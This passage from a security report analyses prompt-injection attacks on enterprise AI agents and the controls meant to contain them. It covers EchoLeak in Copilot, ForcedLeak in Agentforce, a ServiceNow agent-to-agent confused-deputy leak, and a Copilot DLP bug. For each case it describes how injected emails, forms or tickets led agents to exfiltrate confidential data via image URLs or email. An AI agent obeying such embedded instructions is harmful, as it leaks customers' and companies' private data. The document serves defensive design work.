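Some controls protect a system's outer boundary rather than the handovers between its agents. Microsoft's Foundry service offers one control over whose data a hosted agent may use and another over where that agent's code and files persist. The clinic could use these to keep patients' sessions separate, but it would still need a boundary between two agents working in the same patient's session.

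Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records, filters text sent to outside language models. Härtfelder, in *Salesforce*, describes a layer that removes personal data before a request reaches the model, then checks the response for toxic language and injection attempts. This limits what the model's provider receives, but it doesn't determine which of a company's own agents may have the data.

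Dantuluri and Sundi found much looser defaults between agents in three popular frameworks. ServiceNow's agents could also find and call one another without special set-up.

### EchoLeak: out through an approved site

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files, which Microsoft meant to keep inside that company. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) showed that an outsider could extract this material by sending an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot about a topic the email seemed to cover, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions in it, and put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then sent the data out by requesting the image, without a click.

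The attack got past three of Microsoft's controls. A classifier trained to catch injections missed the email because it read like ordinary instructions to an employee. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but didn't recognise every link format. The browser correctly enforced a rule that images could load only from approved sites, but one of the approved Microsoft services would contact an outside server on request, and so passed the data on.

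Two checks and a boundary failed. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time, and a current model might well ignore such an email, but the gap in the boundary didn't depend on the model.

Ravia's team at Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers. Ravia doesn't explain what the fix changed, so it is unclear whether Microsoft redesigned the boundary or only blocked the routes Aim Labs found. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

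### ForcedLeak: an expired address on the list

A similar boundary failed in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, because its list of approved sites was out of date. The security company Noma found the flaw in July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). Businesses can collect public enquiries through a web form and have an agent process them at an employee's request. Noma submitted an enquiry that contained an injection. When an employee asked the agent to handle it, the agent also looked up sensitive customer details and sent them out in an image request. The request went to a domain connected with Salesforce that was still on the approved list. The domain's registration had lapsed, so anyone could have bought it for as little as $5.

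Salesforce recovered the domain. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the company also began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output on 8 September. Salesforce describes this architectural control as a defence that applies after an injection has succeeded, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising one. Someone must still keep the list current, which didn't happen the first time. Agentforce Coworker, a newer product in beta, is stricter. It removes web addresses by default, and Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators how to add the sites they need.

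A list of trusted web addresses does not stop an agent from sending data by email. In 2026, researchers again put an injection into a public Agentforce form, and this time the agent returned customer records by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). The researchers also found that a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, could make a Copilot agent email customer data to an attacker. Microsoft and Salesforce have both issued patches.

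Salesforce's fix was to require human confirmation for email actions by default, according to Claw Times, which cites VentureBeat. Software enforces this step, so the agent can't skip it, but the employee who confirms may approve out of habit.

### Now Assist: one agent calls a more powerful one

The case closest to the clinic's pipeline is ServiceNow's Now Assist, whose agents handle support tickets. AppOmni, a security company, set up a user who could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. When the user tried to open someone else's ticket directly, ServiceNow's access controls blocked the attempt.

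The user then wrote a ticket containing an injection. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent followed the injection and got help from a second agent that could edit records. The contents of a confidential ticket ended up in the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's injection filter was on throughout.

The access controls didn't prevent this confused deputy problem because Now Assist agents run, by default, with the permissions of whoever starts the task. The administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket and edit the user's ticket, so each action was permitted on its own.

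The lack of separation between agents did more damage than the failed filter. Now Assist groups agents that serve the same channel into one team by default and lets each agent discover the others. An administrator who added a harmless ticket-sorting agent could therefore unknowingly give it access to every powerful agent on the channel. Reader lists like those in FIDES would have caught the leak at the last step, because the user wasn't a permitted reader of the confidential ticket.

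ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Aaron Costello, who discovered the attack, told The Hacker News (2025) that it was alarming because it exploited expected behaviour rather than a bug. Customers have to fix the problem themselves. AppOmni advises them to split agents into teams that each do one job, which is an architectural change, and to have a person supervise any tool that edits records or sends email. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these attacks, but both measures use settings that ServiceNow already provides.

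### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised anyway

Early in 2026, a control failed for real users with no attacker involved. Microsoft 365 lets companies label emails confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to keep labelled emails from Copilot. Copilot Chat summarised some of them anyway. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* (Petri) attributes this to a coding error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) dates the discovery to 21 January, and *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February.

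The control here was architectural, and the fault was in the software around the model, which let it summarise text that should have been withheld. An architectural control works only where its code works. The clinic would have the same problem if it checked labels on patient database records but not on drafts that an agent had saved elsewhere.

Microsoft said nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). That is plausible, since Sent Items and Drafts hold a user's own messages. But Copilot's processing of those messages still breached the companies' data-flow policies, which had ruled it out.

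The repaired version can still reveal that a confidential email on a subject exists. When Office 365 for IT Pros tested it with a labelled email about an invented project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the contents. This is harmless when the person asking owns the mailbox, but in a pipeline, the same reply could reveal the email's existence to another agent.

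### "The model is never the control"

That sentence comes from guidance by specialists at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises their advice. They recommend that software limit each search to records the user may see, before any result reaches the model. A policy engine should then check every tool call and refuse any that no rule permits, which they consider the most critical pattern for securing agents.

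AWS has a commercial interest in this advice. *Agentic security*, its post about the guidance, promotes three AWS security products. The central recommendation doesn't depend on those products, though. One of the policy engines the guidance suggests is Open Policy Agent, whose rule language Microsoft also uses in its prototype. The advice also agrees with the experiments by Uppala and by Lee and Lee.

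Limiting searches to the user's permissions would not have prevented EchoLeak or the Now Assist attack, because the employee was allowed to read the company's emails and the administrator was allowed to open the confidential ticket. The violation occurred when the data went to someone else. Refusing unlisted tool calls would help only if the rules also covered who could read the result. A rule that let the administrator's agent edit tickets, without restricting who could read them, would have allowed it to copy the confidential data.

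Like Willison, the guidance also warns against combining sensitive data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent, and that warning fits these cases better. Copilot had all three. The Now Assist agents had all three as a group, with the ticket serving as external communication because the user could read whatever an agent wrote there.

In a separate post, AWS recommends a "security box" of deterministic limits around each agent, but suggests that specialised AI agents might replace some of those limits over time. An injection that reached one of these supervising agents could loosen the restrictions on every agent it supervised.
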